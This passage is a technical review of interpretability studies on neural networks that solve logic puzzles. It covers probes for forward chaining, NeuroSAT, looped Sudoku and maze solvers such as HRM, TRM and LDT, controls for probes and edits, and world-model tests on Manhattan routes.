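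Vompa and Tammet applied the probe to every token of the problem and compared its readings with a logic solver's results. For problems of up to six rounds, networks with more layers had higher F1 scores. The direct task rewards only the answer to the query, so the fact that the network also marks other statements as provable suggests that it derives them as steps towards that answer. Vompa and Tammet see this as a trace of forward chaining.

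A second measurement, of the probe's confidence in the right answer at the query token of an eight-layer network, suggests that the network doesn't use forward chaining alone. When every rule had three premises, confidence settled only once the number of layers matched the number of rounds, as forward chaining predicts. But when every rule had one premise, the number of layers needed was only about log₂ of the number of rounds, so three layers were enough for six rounds.

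A one-premise rule is an edge in a graph, so the network could combine A → B and B → C into A → C and double its reach at every layer, as in path merging. Merging takes more computation when rules have more premises, because the combined rules grow. If two-premise rules derive both A and B, combining them with A ∧ B → C gives a rule with four premises, and combining rules of that size can give one with 16. A network that merges rules where it can and otherwise chains forward would fit the timing in both cases.

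Neither method explains why the networks needed so many layers. Six layers should be enough for six rounds of forward chaining, but in the test above, direct answers needed 48 layers to come within one percentage point of written steps at every number of rounds. Vompa and Tammet acknowledge this mismatch and suggest that the networks may be doing something between the two algorithms.

They report no causal test, so the marks on intermediate statements may not contribute to the direct answer. The same network is also trained to write derivations from the same problem tokens, and marks that show which statements are provable would help with that task even if the direct answer did not depend on them.

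Vompa and Tammet are wary of causal tests that use powerful non-linear probes, because these can make almost any network appear to match any algorithm. A linear edit like the one in the Sudoku study would avoid this. In a problem where C isn't provable, a researcher could push the token for C towards "provable" in an early layer. If the network chains forward, it should then output that D is provable, while the same edit to an unrelated statement should have no effect.

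### Decoding solutions from a graph network

Years before these transformer studies, Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, found complete solutions inside a network trained only to predict whether a formula is satisfiable. Their model, NeuroSAT, is a graph network that keeps one vector for each literal and one for each clause. In every iteration, it updates each clause's vector using messages from the clause's literals, then updates each literal's vector using messages from its clauses and the vector of its negation. After the last iteration, the network computes a vote from each literal's vector and averages the votes to produce its answer.

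NeuroSAT's training formulas had 10 to 40 variables. *Concept Learning in the Wild* (2024) explains that they had to be small because an exact solver labelled them. They came in pairs, one satisfiable and one unsatisfiable, that differed only in the negation of one literal. NeuroSAT correctly classified 85% of 40-variable test formulas, including 96% of the unsatisfiable ones and 73% of the satisfiable ones.

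On a typical satisfiable formula, almost all the literals first vote weakly for "unsatisfiable". After some iterations, they suddenly switch to strong votes for "satisfiable", and their vectors stop changing. At that point, the vectors form two clusters, one for literals that are true in a solution and one for those that are false. Selsam and colleagues separated the clusters with a standard algorithm and tried both ways of labelling them true and false. This gave a satisfying assignment for 70% of the satisfiable formulas.

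The decoder tries only two of the roughly one trillion possible assignments for a 40-variable formula, and it isn't trained on known solutions, so the network itself must have found the solutions that the decoder returns. The decoder finds solutions for 70% of satisfiable formulas, close to the 73% that NeuroSAT recognises, so NeuroSAT rarely answers "satisfiable" without a solution that the decoder can find. Selsam and colleagues didn't edit the clusters to test whether the votes depend on them.

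NeuroSAT can also run for more iterations than it did in training. On formulas with 200 variables, it solved under 10% of the satisfiable ones in the 26 iterations used in training, but 25% in four times as many iterations. The researchers also encoded graph problems, such as colouring, as logical formulas, and NeuroSAT solved 85% of the 4,888 satisfiable ones in 512 iterations. Survey propagation, a hand-designed algorithm that also passes messages between variables and clauses, solved none by itself, which suggests that NeuroSAT had learned something different from survey propagation.

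### Search by gradual adjustment

NeuroSAT probably doesn't rely on unit propagation. Later studies compare graph-network solvers to methods that treat truth values as continuous, with 0 for false and 1 for true. Such a method could give the clause (x0 ∨ x1) the penalty (1 − x0)(1 − x1). With both variables at 0.5, the penalty is 0.25, and raising x0 to 0.9 lowers it to 0.05. The solver adjusts all the variables to reduce the total penalty, then rounds each one to true or false.

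*Understanding GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability through Approximation Algorithms* (2024) points out that a graph network, like semidefinite programming, represents each variable as a vector instead of a single number. Semidefinite programming does this to make optimisation problems with yes-or-no choices easier. The paper also compares the networks to belief propagation, in which variables and clauses exchange estimates of how likely each value is.

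*Neural Approaches to SAT Solving* (2025) studies trained graph networks. Their variable vectors form clusters that correspond to good assignments, and the networks gradually satisfy more clauses. Different random starting vectors can lead to different solutions, and the networks sometimes get stuck in false optima. Standard semidefinite programming has no false optima, so the learned method only partly resembles it. These observations support the idea that the networks optimise gradually, but other forms of local search would behave similarly.

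Gradual adjustment would also explain why NeuroSAT never becomes confident that a formula is unsatisfiable. Propagation with backtracking can prove unsatisfiability by eliminating every branch, but a search that keeps adjusting one assignment can only fail to find a solution. According to Selsam and colleagues, NeuroSAT keeps searching indefinitely on unsatisfiable formulas, without systematically covering the possible assignments.

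The same architecture can learn to recognise unsatisfiable formulas if the training data make that easier. Selsam and colleagues trained a second version on data in which every unsatisfiable formula contained one of three small sets of contradictory clauses. It classified the test set perfectly, and in 98% of cases the literals involved in the contradiction formed their own cluster. The researchers think this version memorised the three patterns, since they found no evidence of a general procedure for proving that a formula is unsatisfiable.

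## Do models that loop over a hidden state deduce, search or guess?

NeuroSAT can keep updating its vectors for any number of steps, and later models apply the same idea to Sudoku and mazes. Two prominent examples are the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), both from 2025. Each keeps a hidden vector for every cell of the grid, passes all the vectors through the same layers repeatedly, and then outputs the whole solution at once without writing a trace.

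The network could follow a long chain of reasoning if every loop added a deduction, such as filling the cells that the previous loop left with only one possible digit. It could also search by backtracking, or guess a complete grid and switch to another if the first is inconsistent. All three methods can produce the same correct solution, so we can't identify the network's method from accuracy alone.

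### How the loop works

HRM has 27 million parameters and two states, a low-level z_L and a high-level z_H. If x̃ is the embedded puzzle, the updates that Rodrigues and Kang describe are

z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H + x̃)

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L)

Here f_L and f_H are separate four-layer transformers in which every cell can attend to every other. One cycle updates z_L twice and then z_H once, and two cycles make a segment. Each segment therefore applies 24 layers, and the maximum of 16 segments applies 384. An output layer produces the digits from z_H, and a small halting component determines after each segment whether the model stops.

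TRM uses one network for both kinds of update, and its Sudoku version has about 5 million parameters. *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning* (Miyanishi and Morimura, 2026) reports that TRM runs three rounds on Sudoku, each with six low-level updates.

Researchers usually test these models on Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard puzzles. They use only 1,000 puzzles for training, which they multiply by relabelling digits and rearranging grids. In *Lattice Deduction Transformers*, Davis, Haller and colleagues (2026) measured 55.4% accuracy for the released HRM and 79.5% for a public reproduction of TRM.

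Rodrigues and Kang trained other models of about the same size as HRM for comparison. Two transformers that loop over a single state solved 51.4% and 48.4% of 500 test puzzles at their best, while an ordinary eight-layer transformer never solved more than 0.4%. The better looped model slightly outperformed HRM, so HRM's accuracy doesn't come from having two states. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of looping from that of depth, though, because the better looped model runs its eight layers 16 times and so does 16 times as much computation per puzzle as the ordinary transformer.

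### Why the state is supposed to settle

HRM's training computes a loss after every segment but sends gradients back only through that segment's final updates. This is much cheaper than tracing the error through all 384 layers. As Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, explain, HRM's designers justify the shortcut by assuming that the state stops changing once it encodes the solution. Such a state is a fixed point:

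z* = F(z*, x̃; θ)

F is one segment and θ its parameters. Differentiating both sides gives

∂z*/∂θ = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂F/∂θ

where J measures how much a small change in the state survives one segment. If J is close to zero, the right-hand side is nearly ∂F/∂θ, which is all that the shortcut computes. With a state of one number and J = 0.1, the shortcut underestimates the gradient by only 10%. With J = 0.9, the true gradient is ten times as large. And if the state keeps moving after it reaches the solution, the equation doesn't apply at all.

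### A Sudoku with one blank

On Sudoku-Extreme, once HRM reaches a correct answer, later segments leave it unchanged, as its designers assumed. Ren and Liu then tested HRM on much easier puzzles, made by removing one row or one cell from a complete grid. It stayed at the solution only about 75% of the time. On some puzzles it found the answer early and then changed it to a wrong one, and on a few it never found the answer, even with a single blank. HRM can also overwrite the clues, because nothing in the architecture forces it to preserve them.

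A solver that had learned to fill naked singles wherever they occur would easily solve these puzzles, so HRM evidently hadn't learned such a general rule. However, its training puzzles were all very hard, and every segment learned to go directly from its current state to the full solution, so it had little training on nearly finished grids. Ren and Liu added a simplified copy of each training puzzle, with some of the blanks filled in. This eliminated the failures on easy puzzles but raised accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme only from 55.0% to 59.9%, so most of HRM's errors on hard puzzles must have another cause.

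### Sudden answers and false solutions

Averaged over many puzzles, HRM's error falls smoothly from segment to segment, as one would expect if each loop added a few deductions. But Ren and Liu found that on individual puzzles, the error drops quickly at first, stays flat for many segments and then either falls suddenly to zero or never does. Sudden drops can produce a smooth average if they happen at different segments. For example, if one of ten puzzles jumps from unsolved to solved in each segment, average accuracy rises by ten points per segment.

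Rodrigues and Kang conclude instead that HRM refines its solution step by step. Part of their evidence comes from freezing z_H. Freezing it after the first segment lowered the share of correct cells by 9.1 percentage points, while freezing it after the first four segments lowered that share by only 2.0. But these are averages too, and the same pattern would appear if HRM jumped to the solutions of different puzzles at different times.

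A sudden jump doesn't prove that HRM guesses, either. Many hard Sudokus depend on one difficult deduction, after which the rest of the grid follows easily. A model could be working towards that deduction in its hidden state while its output digits barely change.

Ren and Liu's better evidence for guessing is that HRM can settle on wrong answers. In one puzzle, they found two fixed points, one correct and one false. When they started the state near the correct one, HRM reached the solution in one or two segments. Starting near the false one trapped it for many segments or for good. To see what made the false answer attractive, they counted its rule violations:

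E = Σ_u Σ_d max(0, count(d, u) − 1)

The sum covers every substructure u and digit d, so a row with two 5s and no 3 adds 1. Along a straight line from the false fixed point to the true one, E first rose slightly and then fell to zero. So the false answer was nearly legal, and small changes made it worse. Local search and some of the graph networks for satisfiability get stuck in the same way. Ren and Liu think it is too early to say that HRM minimises E, and a few trajectories in a two-dimensional projection couldn't show that it does.

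False fixed points may not be HRM's most common way to fail. Rodrigues and Kang tracked HRM's state on 200 puzzles, of which it solved 93. On the solved puzzles, the state's change per segment fell from about 3.0 to 0.09. On the 107 failures, the states stayed spread out and kept oscillating. This better fits another pattern Ren and Liu describe, in which the state wanders without settling. Rodrigues and Kang link the oscillation to Ren and Liu's false fixed points, but a state that is still moving hasn't settled on one.

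### What happens when looping continues

A model whose hidden state keeps changing might reach the solution if it runs for more loops. Inui, Konishi and Kawahara (2026) tested this in *Invariant-Measure Reasoners* on Equilibrium Reasoners, related models trained so that their state settles. They ran these models for 1,024 loops on Sudoku-Extreme and 512 on mazes, and counted a state as settled if it changed by less than 5% in each of the last 64 loops.

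After all those loops, 4.1% of the Sudoku states and 14.7% of the maze states were still moving. Every settled Sudoku state gave the correct solution, and so did 98.5% of the settled maze states. Where the state was still moving, the answer also kept changing in 96.4% of the Sudokus and 83.0% of the mazes. In one maze, the answer alternated between right and wrong as the state cycled, so whether the model solved the maze depended on when it stopped.

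Inui and colleagues therefore average the logits over the whole run:

ẑ_T = (1/T) Σ_t g(s_t)

Here g is the output layer and s_t is the state after loop t. Suppose the correct digit in a cell leads its rival by 3 logits in 60% of the loops and trails it by 2 in the rest. Its average lead is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 = 1, so the averaged answer is right and no longer flips. If it trails by 5 instead, the average lead is −0.2 and the answer is consistently wrong.

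When Inui and colleagues retrained only the output layer of the Sudoku model, the share of moving states with changing answers fell from 96.4% to 16.9%, but 79.7% now gave the same wrong answer throughout. Training the whole model to predict from averages worked much better. In a version with a slightly smaller state, about half of the Sudoku runs never settled, though this share varied widely between training runs. Of these unsettled runs, 97.9% still gave a constant, correct answer, so a looped model doesn't need to reach a fixed point to solve a puzzle.

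The team also ran an older convolutional maze solver for 5,000 loops. It had been trained on 9×9 mazes in which the start always had one open neighbour. It solved every test maze with one open neighbour at the start, even at 99×99. When the start had three open neighbours, it gave a constant correct answer in only 25.3% of mazes and a constant wrong one in 57.9%. More loops let this model handle longer routes but didn't correct these errors, apparently because its procedure depends on how the maze begins.

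### Several attempts at the same puzzle

If HRM's success depends on its starting state, several different attempts should work better than one. Ren and Liu made nine relabelled copies of each puzzle, for example by swapping all the 3s and 7s. They also ran ten versions of the model saved at different times during training. In each case, they took a majority vote among the runs that HRM itself halted.

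| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| One run | 55.0% |
| Ten saved versions | 64.2% |
| Relabelled copies | 73.2% |
| Both | 85.4% |
| Both, plus easier training puzzles | 96.9% |

Excluding the runs that never halt probably helps a lot, because a wandering state is less likely to trigger the halting component. The vote can then give the right answer even when only a few runs succeed and many fail.

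Ren and Liu see these gains as further evidence of guessing, because the number of attempts should matter less to a careful reasoner. But conventional solvers whose deductions are all valid also benefit from restarts when they have to guess. The effect of relabelling is more informative, because swapping 3s and 7s doesn't change a puzzle's logic. A solver that applied the same rules to every digit would solve both versions or neither. HRM has a separate learned vector for each digit and seems to treat the digits somewhat differently, even though its training included relabelled puzzles.

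### What the two states contain

Rodrigues and Kang tested what the high-level state (z_H) and the low-level state (z_L) do by replacing one or the other with zeros. Zeroing z_L in a single segment of a Sudoku run lowered cell accuracy by at most one percentage point. Zeroing z_H lowered it by 6.8 points in the first segment and 26.0 in the last. The low-level state still matters over a whole run, since zeroing either state in every segment lowered accuracy by 19.3 points.

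Replacing z_H with the state from another puzzle in the last segment reduced cell accuracy from 78.3% to 11.6%. Two unrelated Sudoku solutions agree in about one cell in nine, or 11.1%, so HRM was apparently writing an answer to the other puzzle. Swapping the state after a few segments lowered accuracy by 60.6 points, even though HRM receives the real clues again at every low-level update. A solver that checked its grid against the clues in each loop should have recovered in the remaining segments.

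In 30×30 mazes, the share of valid paths rose from 24.7% to 88.7% between the first two segments, then levelled off near 93%. From the fifth segment on, inserting z_L from another maze reduced the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 points, while inserting z_H had little effect until the last segment. The intermediate route in mazes is therefore easier to replace through z_L, whereas in Sudoku the evolving solution is in z_H.

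### Directions and features no better than random ones

Rodrigues and Kang also trained linear probes on the states. In the final segment, probes on z_H detected whether a Sudoku cell was part of a row, column or box violation with about 88% accuracy, and whether its digit was correct with 82.5%. HRM fills about 82% of cells correctly, so a probe that always answered "correct" would do about as well on the second task.

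They then removed each probe's direction ŵ from the state:

z ← z − (z · ŵ) ŵ

The output changed very little, and no more than when they removed random directions, unlike in the ordinary Sudoku transformer.

One possible explanation for the null result is that HRM doesn't use the information. A violation is a property of its current answer, so it may be readable from the state without guiding the next update. But the edit also removes only one direction out of 512, which would do little if HRM stored the same information in several directions. HRM also receives the puzzle again at each low-level update and could rebuild what the edit removed. And a direction can work well for reading a feature but poorly for changing it, as with the Manhattan taxi model. The experiment rules out a strong dependence on these directions, but HRM might still track violations in some other form.

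Sparse autoencoders didn't isolate important features either. Removing the 50 most active features lowered Sudoku cell accuracy by 3.63 points, and removing 50 random ones lowered it by 3.40. In mazes, the same removals lowered the share of valid paths by 2.99 and 3.35 points, respectively. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that HRM spreads its computation across the whole state.

The shortcut in HRM's training might have caused this, so they trained another HRM with gradients through all the updates in a segment. Removing features now reduced accuracy far more, but it still made no difference which ones were removed. Cell accuracy fell by 29.64 points after removing the most active features and by 29.63 after removing random ones.

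Such close agreement suggests that the removed features may not have caused the damage. To remove a feature, the researchers replaced HRM's state with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which is never perfect, and compared the result with an unmodified run. If reconstruction errors caused most of the loss, any set of 50 features would appear equally important. Comparing with a run on the complete reconstruction would remove this effect. The researchers also ranked features by how active they were, so the test could have missed a feature that is rarely active but essential.

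### How far one cell's influence reaches

Miyanishi and Morimura studied which cells affect which others. They added random noise to one cell's vector, measured the resulting change A[u, v] at every cell u, and calculated the share that stayed near the disturbed cell v:

L(v) = Σ_{u near v} A[u, v] / Σ_u A[u, v]

In mazes, "near" means at most one step away along the path. An even spread would put 2.6% of the change near the disturbance, but for the high-level state, z_H, the share was 37% in HRM and 58% in TRM. So z_H changes mostly locally within one cycle. In TRM, the share fell to 3.9% once the disturbance had passed into another cycle, so the disturbance had by then reached almost the entire path.

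For Sudoku, "near" means in the same box, and an even spread would give 11%. HRM's share was about 37% for both states. A disturbance that equally affected the cell itself and the 20 cells that share its row, column or box, and no others, would give 43%, because nine of those 21 cells are in the box. HRM's figure is roughly what constraint propagation would produce, but the measure ignores rows and columns, so it can't distinguish this from a general preference for nearby cells. TRM's 15% to 19% is much closer to an even spread.

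Local changes that accumulate over several loops would fit step-by-step deduction and local search equally well, because local search also starts with the cells involved when it repairs a violated constraint.

### A looped model with an explicit list of candidates

HRM's intermediate state is hard to interpret because it is a set of unlabelled vectors. The Lattice Deduction Transformer (LDT) by Davis and colleagues instead passes a list of candidate digits for each cell from one step to the next. At every step, the network gives each remaining candidate a probability, and LDT deletes candidates with a probability below about 0.1. If a cell has no candidates left, or a separate detector reports a conflict, LDT restarts that attempt from the original puzzle. If any cell still has several candidates, LDT picks one such cell at random, sets it to the digit the network rates highest, and continues.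 LDT runs many attempts in parallel.

The ideal step would keep a digit only if some solution that fits the current list uses it. A wrong deletion is permanent within an attempt, so training penalises it eight times as heavily as wrongly keeping a digit. When LDT can't finish a puzzle, it gives no answer.

LDT, which has 800,000 parameters and was trained on 1,000 puzzles, solved 99.988% of Sudoku-Extreme within 1,000 rounds of search and 99.999% within 10,000. With the 1,000-round limit, it gave four wrong answers in 1.27 million attempts. LDT relied heavily on search. The first step alone solved only 10.9% of the puzzles, and as the limit rose from one round to 10,000, the share left unsolved fell from 75% to 0.0025%. Longer training reduced the need for search, cutting the median number of successive network passes per puzzle from 1,142 to 162.

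Search also helped with puzzles of unfamiliar sizes. Davis and colleagues trained LDT on a Sudoku variant made of hexagons and tested it on larger puzzles. Taking the highest-scoring digit in every cell after a single pass solved 78.9%, and the full procedure solved 99.4%. In another test, LDT trained on smaller puzzles and faced a wider range of larger ones. It solved 77.2% and answered 15.8% wrongly. LDT's ability to abstain therefore depends on how accurate the network's deletions and conflict detector remain on the new puzzles.

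### One pass and a deleted digit

Komissarov (2026), in *Anatomy of a Sound Neural Reasoner*, disputes that models like LDT reason step by step. He rebuilt LDT and then built his own version, CoLT, which gives its attention heads information about which cells share a row, column or box and can backtrack instead of starting over. CoLT solved all 180 test puzzles with a 6×6 grid and 20 clues, and its first pass reduced every blank cell to one digit, so there was nothing left to search.

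Komissarov then gave the same model 180 puzzles with only 14 clues, and it solved 137. In the other 43, and only in those, the first pass deleted a digit that the solution needed. Nothing restores a deleted digit, so the search could not have solved these puzzles. Backtracking instead of restarting reduced the number of wrong grids produced along the way from 74,864 to 50, but it solved exactly the same puzzles. Lowering the deletion threshold from 0.10 to 0.02 didn't save any of the needed digits, so the network had ruled them out with high confidence.

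LDT attempts the whole puzzle in its first pass because of its training target. When a puzzle has one solution, the ideal step keeps only the digits in that solution. A perfectly trained network would therefore fill the grid in one step, and a slightly imperfect one would sometimes delete a correct digit. HRM's segments also learn to go directly to the solution.

Relabelling digits helped here too. Komissarov ran the first pass on eight relabelled copies of each puzzle and kept any digit that the model kept in at least one copy. The share of puzzles that lost a needed digit in the first pass fell from 23.9% to 1.7%, and the model solved all 180 puzzles. Running the same copy eight times changed nothing. For 9×9 puzzles with 25 clues, adding relabelled puzzles to training raised accuracy from below 1% to 96.5%. The improved model still filled 94% to 96% of the blank cells in its first pass,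 but it now almost always chose the right digit.

These findings contradict those of Davis and colleagues less than they first appear to. A conventional solver needed no guesses on the typical 6×6 puzzle in Komissarov's tests, even with 14 clues, so search could add little. But on Sudoku-Extreme, LDT's first pass usually doesn't finish the puzzle. Komissarov also reports that search improves accuracy when the model has to colour a graph from scratch. Another difference is that the original LDT randomly relabels the puzzle at every step, which his versions didn't do by default. When Davis and colleagues turned off relabelling and the other rearrangements in both training and testing, accuracy dropped to 31.6%, which supports his explanation of the errors.

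A single pass can also contain many steps. In LDT, each pass runs four layers 16 times before it deletes anything. Running them once instead of 16 times cut accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 99.9% to 48%. CoLT inherits this inner loop, so it could still be chaining deductions when it fills the grid in one pass.

Komissarov found some evidence of deduction in a version trained only on 4×4 and 6×6 grids. On 9×9 grids, 97.7% of the digits it deleted were correct deletions, and it made about 60% of all possible correct deletions. Ordinary constraint propagation accounts for nearly all of the possible deletions. On the few that require more, only a third of the model's deletions were correct. The model therefore applied mostly propagation to the larger grid.

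Nobody has shown whether the inner loop does this propagation one step at a time. LDT produces a full set of candidate probabilities after each of its 16 inner runs, so researchers could check whether cells that take more deductions to solve become certain later. They could then change one early cell and see whether the cells that follow from it change in the same order.

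## When does readable information show how a model works?

In the recurrent solver HRM, probes could detect rule violations, but removing the directions they used had no more effect than removing random ones. A probe can also succeed before a model has inferred anything, if the fact can be read from almost any mixture of the input tokens. How likely that is depends on the puzzle.

### What an average of the clues already contains

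In a legal Sudoku, no row contains the same digit twice. Whether row 3 contains a 9 is therefore a plain count of clues, which can only be 0 or 1:

present(9, row 3) = number of clues of the form `R3C_=9`

Suppose each of the 729 placement tokens has its own direction e_t, at right angles to the others, and an attention head at the end-of-clues marker spreads its attention evenly over n clues. The head then writes

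x = (1/n) Σ_t e_t

A probe can test for a 9 in row 3 by summing the nine directions that represent a 9 in each of the row's cells. If the network has only averaged n input vectors, the probe's score is 1/n when the row has a 9 and 0 when it doesn't, so a low threshold separates the two cases perfectly. The real model's residual stream is too narrow for the directions for every cell and digit to be at right angles, so a probe on a plain average would make some errors, but the average would still contain much of the answer.

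A weighted sum of clue tokens can also test whether a digit is a candidate for an empty cell, because a digit is ruled out if it appears in any of the 20 cells that share a row, column or box with that cell.

Mazes and logical formulas are different because their facts depend on pairs of tokens. These two lists of connections describe different walls but contain the same cells:

`(0,0) ↔ (0,1) ; (1,0) ↔ (1,1) ;`

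`(0,0) ↔ (1,0) ; (0,1) ↔ (1,1) ;`

In 2-SAT, the pairing can decide the answer. The first formula below is satisfiable if exactly one variable is true, while the second is unsatisfiable, even though each literal occurs twice in both:

`( x0 x1 ) ( x0 x1 ) ( ¬x0 ¬x1 ) ( ¬x0 ¬x1 )`

`( x0 x1 ) ( x0 ¬x1 ) ( ¬x0 x1 ) ( ¬x0 ¬x1 )`

The average of the tokens is the same in these cases, so some layer has to bind each pair. In the maze models that Spies and colleagues studied, the first layer does this by copying information about both cells to the semicolon after them. At that position, even a simple sum of the two cell vectors identifies the connection. But if a later head averaged many such sums, the information about which cells are paired would be lost, unless the network had first given each connection its own direction.

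Ivanitskiy and colleagues' probes are harder to explain away than the Sudoku probes because they read jirpy's walls at the path marker, after this second gathering. An average still carries some information about a maze, though. A cell occurs in the list once for each of its open sides, so a cell that occurs only once is a dead end. A probe could use these counts to beat the 65% that constant answers achieve, but nobody has measured by how much.

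### Does the Sudoku model do more than average?

Kniazev and Fijalkow found that the Sudoku probes become perfect only at layer 4. If the probes simply read an average of the clues, they should work about as well after the first layer as they do later. Probes trained on layers 1 to 3 also failed on every later layer, while those trained on any layer from 4 to 7 worked almost perfectly on the other layers in that range. The model evidently reorganises the information around layer 4.

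The scoring probably exaggerates how sudden this is. A reading counts as correct only if the probes get a digit's status right in all 27 rows, columns and boxes. If each probe were right 97% of the time, independently of the others, 44% of readings would be correct. If each were right 99.9% of the time, 97% of readings would be correct. However, the probes' squared error and AUC, which don't require 27 correct answers at once, also reach their best levels at about layer 4.

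The results for the contents of individual cells are also evidence against averaging. A single clue token determines what a cell contains, so a plain average should make contents at least as easy to read as presence, but the probes for contents reached only 80%. These probes may have been at a disadvantage, because most cells start empty and a probe can learn a cell's digit only from puzzles that give it.

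The angles between the candidate probes are weaker evidence than they first appear. Under the averaging hypothesis, the probe for a cell would add up the clue tokens of its 20 related cells. If it weighted them equally, the cosine similarity between the probes for two cells would be the number of related cells those two cells share, divided by 20. Two cells that share only a row have seven related cells in common, so their probes would have a similarity of 0.35. That is almost the same as the 1/3 expected from separate row, column and box directions.

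| What the two cells share | Average of clues | Separate directions | Measured at layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row and box | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Row only | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Box only | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| None, but boxes in the same strip of three | 0.30 | 0 | 0.05–0.06 |
| None, and boxes in different strips | 0.10 | 0 | −0.02 |

The first three rows fit both hypotheses, but the last two clearly favour separate directions. However, at layer 3, cells whose boxes lie in the same vertical strip have a similarity of 0.24, which is closer to the averaging prediction. These predictions are rough because they assume unrelated token vectors and equal weights.

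### Controls for probes

An untrained network would be a more direct test, but Kniazev and Fijalkow report no such baseline for Sudoku. With random weights, attention is nearly even, so the marker would receive roughly the average of the clues, and probes trained on it would measure how much can be read from that average. As Yuan and Søgaard recount, the non-linear Othello probes had an error of 26.2% on an untrained network and 1.7% on the trained one.

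Scrambled labels test something else, namely how much a probe can learn by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to identify parts of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept in every sentence. They then calculated

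selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so its high accuracy on the real labels reveals much less about ELMo's vectors. Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's second layer gave slightly lower accuracy (96.6%) than the first but higher selectivity (31.4 points).

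The random labels have to follow a rule that the probe can learn and apply to the test puzzles. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), a study of geographical knowledge, shuffled the correct answers among the examples ten times and averaged the results. Shuffling presence labels between Sudoku puzzles would make the control too easy to beat, because no rule would carry over to the test puzzles and the probe would fail whether or not the model had averaged the clues.

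A better control for Sudoku would be to pick nine cells at random and train a probe to detect whether a given digit appears among them. This requires the same kind of sum over clue tokens as it would for a real row, but the random group has no role in the rules. Probes for random groups should do about as well as probes for real rows if the model merely averages the clues, and much worse if it organises them by row, column and box.

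*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the common assumption that a high score on a control task must come from the probe. Its own probing method scored 74.48% on random parts of speech, and it argues that the model's vectors may already encode what the task requires. This objection matters when a control task is used to judge the probe. Imaginary rows are used to find out which groups the vectors encode, so a high score on them would be informative.

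Probes applied along a trace also need a control for how far the solution has progressed. Each row contains more digits as the grid fills up, so a probe could score well by detecting progress alone. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states from a chain of written reasoning would work as patches. Early positions worked more often, so the probes could have relied on position. To test this, the paper shuffled the labels among states at the same position and retrained the probes. The original probes' AUC was higher than that of the retrained probes by an average of 0.28 for one language model and 0.26 for another, so position alone couldn't explain their success. Kniazev and Fijalkow plot their AUC separately for each number of empty cells, which should largely prevent this shortcut from inflating their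 Sudoku results.

### Controls for edits

The natural control for an edit is to add a random vector of the same length at the same layer. The lengths should match because the network rescales the residual stream, so a longer vector does more to weaken everything else in it.

Kniazev and Fijalkow don't report this control. It would help explain why their edits lowered the target placement's logit considerably even at the earliest layers, where the model hasn't yet built clean presence facts. The early probes may have found a cruder version of those facts, or the edits may have done general damage.

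Random vectors are a weak comparison in one respect, because most point in directions the model never uses. A stricter comparison would be to edit a real fact about an unrelated row, much as Beckmann and colleagues used random intersections as a control in the Manhattan taxi model.

The edited state should also resemble one that the model could reach by itself. For their average results, Kniazev and Fijalkow took 300 board states and changed the facts for a placement's row, column and box together, using values from the same puzzle one move later:

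x′ = x + Σ_S (ŵ_S · x_next − ŵ_S · x) ŵ_S

Here ŵ_S is a presence direction scaled to length 1. The edit changes all three facts at once, as a real placement would, but still leaves the cell itself marked as empty. Copying a whole vector from another run avoids such mixed states, and Brinkmann and colleagues did this in their tree-searching model. By contrast, the program that Palumbo and colleagues tested with their four axioms needed artificially strong neuron activations to reproduce the 2-SAT model's answers.

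### Legal turns and an incoherent map

A fact that a model demonstrably uses may be only part of what it needs. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model's predictions are consistent as a whole. It begins with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. With 1,000 rows, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in over 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. Checking whether each predicted move is legal can therefore be a very weak test.

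Their alternative uses a result from the theory of formal languages, the Myhill–Nerode theorem. If two situations are really different, some continuation is legal in one and illegal in the other, though it may be many moves long. Vafa and colleagues derive two tests from this:

- **Compression:** after two routes that lead to the same intersection with the same destination, the model should accept the same continuations.
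- **Distinction:** after two routes that lead to different situations, the model should accept different continuations, and the differences should be the real ones.

Three transformers learned from turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The first trained on shortest paths, the second on shortest paths from maps with slightly altered distances, and the third on random walks.

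| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3% | 10% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Altered shortest paths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are real, and recall is the share of real distinctions that it makes. The figures of 100% are rounded. All three models score very well on the first two measures, but only the one trained on random walks reliably distinguishes situations, and even that model often treats two routes to the same place as if they led to different places.

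The compression test gives a pair of routes a score of zero if the model accepts even one continuation after the first route but not after the second. "Accepting" means giving every turn a probability above 1%, so a difference between 0.9% and 1.1% can count as a failure. The low compression scores may therefore overstate the practical problem. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) criticises the sensitivity of such thresholds and proposes using adversarial sequences instead.

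Vafa and colleagues tested the same weakness with detours, which require no acceptance threshold. They replaced some of each model's turns with random legal ones and checked whether it still produced a valid route. The model trained on shortest paths succeeded 99% of the time with no detours, 69% when 1% of turns were replaced, and 8% when 10% were replaced. The model trained on random walks still succeeded 97% of the time with half of its turns replaced and 74% with three quarters replaced. Shortest paths never include a wrong turn, so training on them provides no examples of recovering from one.

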